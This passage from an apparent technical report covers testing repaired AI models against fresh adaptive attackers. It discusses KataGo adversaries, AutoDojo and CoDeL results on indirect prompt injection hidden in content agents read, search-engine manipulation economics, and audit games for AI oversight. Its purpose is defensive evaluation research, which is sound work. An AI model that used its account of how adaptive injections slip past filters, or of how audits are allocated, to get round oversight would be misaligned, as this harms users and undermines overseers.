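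The repairs did make KataGo harder to beat. The adversary that won 81% of its games won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. After the ring practice, Wang and colleagues needed more computing for each gain in win rate, and they think much more practice of this kind might make an attack require an impractical amount of computing. The evidence suggests that the repairs only partly fixed the flaw.

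Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy place to build a robust program, because the rules allow an attacker only a limited number of moves and the program is already much better than people. A language model has to cope with any text. But the adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position, while someone attacking a commercial language model can usually only send it text and read the reply.

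### The acceptance test

An acceptance test decides whether a repaired model is ready for use. The developer should set the pass marks before seeing any results, and then work through these steps:

1. Freeze the repaired model, along with its instructions, temperature, filters and tools. Changing any of them later means starting the test again.
2. Train a fresh attacker against the frozen model, with a stated budget. After training stops, measure its success on new attempts.
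3. Test types of attack that the developer deliberately left out of the repair. If the purchasing agent trained on invented deadlines and rival buyers, this step could use sellers who complain, flatter or invent recalls.
4. Replay the old attacks, including those from early rounds of training, to check that the model hasn't forgotten an earlier defence.
5. Measure over-refusal on harmless requests that look suspicious.
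6. Measure ordinary ability on the tasks the model had before the repair.
7. Measure cooperation with honest partners. A purchasing agent that places only small orders would be safe from dishonest suppliers but would fail this step.

The test against a fresh attacker comes early because it is the most likely to show that the model needs more training, which would make any measurements already taken out of date. Replaying old attacks is the easiest test to pass. After nine rounds of adversarial training, KataGo beat every adversary it had trained against but lost 81% of its games to a fresh one.

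The attacker's budget should specify how many times it may query the model, how much computing it uses, what it can see, where its training starts and how many separate runs the developer tries. The starting point can affect the result. The fresh adversary that beat the nine-round KataGo had not trained against any of the intermediate versions, and it needed little computing to win when KataGo searched few positions per move. Another adversary, which had trained through all nine rounds and then against the finished program, won 42% of its games even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. By this report's definition the second adversary isn't fresh, since its earlier versions helped to train KataGo. A developer should run both kinds and report both results.

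Developers also need to look for small losses in steps 5 to 7. Wang and colleagues described KataGo with the passing rule as about as strong as the original, because it won 456 of their 1,000 games. If the two were equally strong, it would win that few games less than 1% of the time. The rule probably weakened KataGo slightly, though that may be well worth accepting.

New attackers don't always need much computing. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an automatic test for indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a hotel review. A second language model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and uses that to write the next one, for a small fixed number of tries. This second model has no information about which defence the agent uses.

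PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, blocked every attack in a standard fixed set when it protected an agent built on GPT-4o mini. AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. Five defences had kept the success rate of the fixed attacks near zero on that agent, but the adaptive attacks got through four of them. The exception was Progent, one of a group of defences that limit what an agent may do instead of trying to recognise bad text. Adaptive attacks can therefore reveal differences between defences that looked equally good against fixed attacks.

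AutoDojo's attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request did not specify the action, for example when it told the agent to do whatever a message asked. An acceptance test that contains only precise requests will overstate a model's safety for people who delegate more loosely.

### What a developer may claim

Suppose a developer's old attackers succeed in 40% of attempts before a repair and 5% after it, but a new attacker trained with 20,000 queries succeeds in 35%.

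The developer can report that the attacks it had collected now succeed 5% of the time instead of 40%, and that an attacker with 20,000 queries found new ones that succeed 35% of the time. It shouldn't say that the repair cut attack success by 88%, because that figure describes only attackers who don't adapt. The 35% figure comes from a trained opponent, so it is only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

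It also can't conclude that the repair reduced the risk from 40% to 35%. Those numbers come from different attackers, and the fresh one might have done much better than 40% against the original model. The developer needs to train another attacker against the original model with the same budget. Here are two possible results:

| | Original model | Repaired model |
|---|---|---|
| Old attackers | 40% | 5% |
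| Fresh attacker, if the repair helped broadly | 85% | 35% |
| Fresh attacker, if the repair blocked only known attacks | 38% | 35% |

In the second row, the repair more than halved an adaptive attacker's success rate. In the third, an adaptive attacker succeeded about as often as before the repair. With 400 attempts in each test, a three-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The developer should repeat the attacker's training several times. If three runs reach success rates of 12%, 20% and 35%, the highest rate matters most, because a real attacker can also try more than once and keep the best result. The developer should then measure the best run's success rate again on new attempts.

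Even when no attack succeeds, the result needs an upper bound on the attacker's success rate. If a fresh attacker fails in all of 100 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, and a stronger attacker might succeed more often.

If the repair fails, the developer would naturally train the model on the new attacks. The attacker that found them then becomes part of the repair, so the developer needs a new attacker for the next test. The developer should also keep some attack types out of training throughout, so that some remain for step 3.

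### CoDeL and attacks it hadn't seen

In *CODEL*, Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026) trained agents to resist indirect prompt injection and then tested them on new attacks. In each round of their co-training method, CoDeL, a separate language model searches for injections that still work on the current agent, favouring those that cause harm only several steps after the agent reads them. The agent then trains on its failures, with rewards for resisting the injection and for finishing the user's task.

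On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks and attacks, the method cut attack success against Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4% to 4.2%. A low attack success rate in training can overstate how robust an agent is. In a comparison run, the researchers trained the agent on a fixed set of attacks, and success fell to 0% on those attacks but was 9.7% on the test set. With the full method, success was 3.2% in the last training round and 4.2% on the test set.

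The researchers then evaluated the agent on two test sets whose attacks it hadn't trained on. On AutoDojo, attacks succeeded 8.1% of the time against CoDeL and 18.9% against Meta-SecAlign, the strongest of the other defences. On ASPI, which also uses adaptive attacks, the rates were 12.4% and 17.5%.

It is only partly clear whether the attackers were optimised against CoDeL. Yang and colleagues say that both tests adapt their injections to the defence under test, which is how AutoDojo works. But they don't say how many tries the attacker had, and AutoDojo's search is small by design. The 8.1% is therefore evidence of how CoDeL performs against a modest attacker who adapts. Both tests also build on AgentDojo, where the agent trained, so they change the attacks more than the environment the agent works in.

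A third test gives weaker evidence. It uses 132 delayed attacks, which the researchers collected by running CoDeL's own search against an agent that didn't train in response. CoDeL had the lowest attack success at every length of delay. However, the researchers didn't optimise these attacks against the finished CoDeL agent, and the same search method supplied CoDeL's training attacks, which gives it an advantage over the other defences. The test is therefore closer to trying new examples of a familiar type of attack than to trying a new type.

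The same search would make a good new attacker. Against the agent that didn't train, it raised attack success from 27.3% to 66.2%. Running it against the finished agent would show how much of that increase the defence removes. This test should also be practical, since a complete CoDeL training run took about 14 hours on eight graphics processors, plus about $20 for the attacking model.

CoDeL does well on the usefulness checks. Without any attack, the Qwen agent finished 77.9% of its tasks after training, up from 63.2% before. Results for the TSGuard filter show why these checks are necessary. With the filter, attacks on an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded only 3.4% of the time, but the agent completed none of its tasks while under attack.

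CoDeL's rewards are one reason it avoids this. Acting on a harmless message earns 3.2 points, acting on an attack loses 10.5, and refusing and stopping loses 0.5 either way. The agent should therefore refuse only when it estimates the chance of an attack at more than 27%. Yang and colleagues calculated that a larger penalty for falling for an attack would lower this threshold to about 21%, which they expected to cause widespread refusals. All of these results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers leave open whether the method works on larger ones.

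### When attackers weigh the cost

A repair can deter attackers by making attacks unprofitable, even if some would still succeed. Suppose a successful attack is worth $10 to an attacker and each attempt costs $1. At a 40% success rate, the attacker makes an average of $3 per attempt. At 5%, the attacker loses an average of 50 cents per attempt and has no financial reason to continue. But if a success is worth $1,000, a 5% success rate still brings in an average of $49 per attempt.

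The cost of finding a new attack also matters. If training the fresh attacker that succeeds 35% of the time costs $2,000, an attacker who earns $2.50 per attempt with $10 at stake needs 800 attempts to recover the money. This is another reason to publish the attacker's budget with its success rate.

When attackers compete with one another, a lower success rate can lead to more attacks. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two companies that sell the same product through a search engine built on a language model. Each can plant text on its own web pages to make the model favour its product. The market is worth 1 in every period, and the companies split it equally if neither attacks.

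An attack costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. A company that succeeds alone takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market worth only $\beta$, because manipulation has made the search results worse. Neither company attacks until the other does, and after that both attack forever. The discount factor $\delta$ is the value of next period's profit compared with the same profit now. Hu proves that the companies will refrain from attacking when:

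$$\delta \;\ge\; \delta^* = \frac{p-2c}{p-\beta p^2+p^2}$$

The numerator is twice the immediate gain from attacking first. The denominator is twice the difference in payoff between attacking an unsuspecting rival and fighting one that also attacks.

In one of Hu's settings, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the cost is $0.1p^2$, so stronger attacks cost more. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.6. All later periods together then count 1.5 times as much as the present one, which gives these results:

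| Attack success rate | Threshold $\delta^*$ | Gain now from attacking first | Later losses, at present value | Does attacking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.57 | 0.336 | 0.384 | No |
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.225 | 0.150 | Yes |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.096 | 0.024 | Yes |

A defence that lowers the success rate from 80% to 50% makes attacking worthwhile. It reduces the first attacker's gain by a third, but it cuts the later losses by more than half, because the rival's retaliation is also weaker and each attack does less damage.

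The result depends on weaker attacks costing less. If every attack instead costs 0.1 whatever its success rate, the threshold falls from 0.51 to 0.46 as the success rate drops from 80% to 50%, so the defence helps. At a 20% success rate, the threshold is zero and attacking is never worthwhile.

The result also changes if the companies can choose how strong their attacks are. With the costs in the table, a company does best with an attack that succeeds about 36% of the time. A defence that caps the success rate at 40% therefore has no effect on the company, even if 80% was possible before. Hu calls this a futile defence region. With this choice, a lower cap can never encourage attacks, because the companies could already have chosen weaker ones.

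Hu recommends penalising attempted attacks whether or not they succeed. In this example, an extra cost of 0.04 for every period in which a company attacks would make attacking unprofitable at any success rate. This cost is 8% of what each company earns per period when neither attacks.

The model isn't based on data, and it assumes that each company always sees whether the other has attacked. It applies best to rivals who can retaliate, such as sellers on the same marketplace. A person trying to get a harmful answer from a chatbot faces no retaliation, so a lower success rate simply makes an attack less attractive to them.

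### Dividing a limited number of audits

Penalising attempts requires catching them, and few companies can check everything. A Stackelberg security game models this problem. A defender with too few resources to protect all its targets commits to a plan, usually a random one. The attacker learns the probabilities and picks a target. Each side's payoff depends on which target is attacked and whether the defender is protecting it.

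Suppose a company can audit its invoices for either machine parts or office supplies each week, but not both. A dishonest supplier can submit one false invoice a week. If the company doesn't audit it, the supplier gains $1,000 on machine parts or $400 on office supplies, and the company loses the same amount. If the company audits it, the supplier pays a $200 penalty and the company loses nothing.

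| Chance of auditing machine parts | Supplier's average from machine parts | Supplier's average from office supplies | Supplier chooses | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −$200 | $400 | Office supplies | $400 |
| 75% | $100 | $250 | Office supplies | $300 |
| 67% | $200 | $200 | Either | $267 or $333 |
| 50% | $400 | $100 | Machine parts | $500 |

The company should audit machine parts slightly more than two thirds of the time. The supplier then slightly prefers to cheat on office supplies, and the company loses about $267 a week. Always auditing the more valuable invoices is worse, because the supplier would cheat on the others instead.

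The audits must also be unpredictable. If the company alternated between the two types, the supplier could cheat on whichever one wasn't being audited that week and gain an average of $700. A larger penalty would help more than better scheduling. With a $640 penalty and machine parts audited in 61% of weeks, neither kind of false invoice would be profitable.

*Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes using these games to oversee AI systems. One use is deciding which human feedback to recheck when some of the people giving it may be trying to corrupt a model's training. Another is dividing reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, where errors differ in how often they occur and how much harm they do. A developer could divide the hours for an acceptance test in the same way. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the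 Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used such games to plan patrols.

Real attackers may not know the audit probabilities. Kim and colleagues assume that they do, and defend this as cautious because a plan that works against an informed attacker will probably work against a less informed one.

Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and they acknowledge that the payoffs are hard to estimate for AI systems. Errors in these estimates can be expensive. If a false invoice for machine parts were really worth $2,000, the plan above would lose the company an average of about $667 a week instead of $267. The researchers also point out that human reviewers and weaker models make different kinds of mistakes, and that there is not yet a common way to include both in one game.
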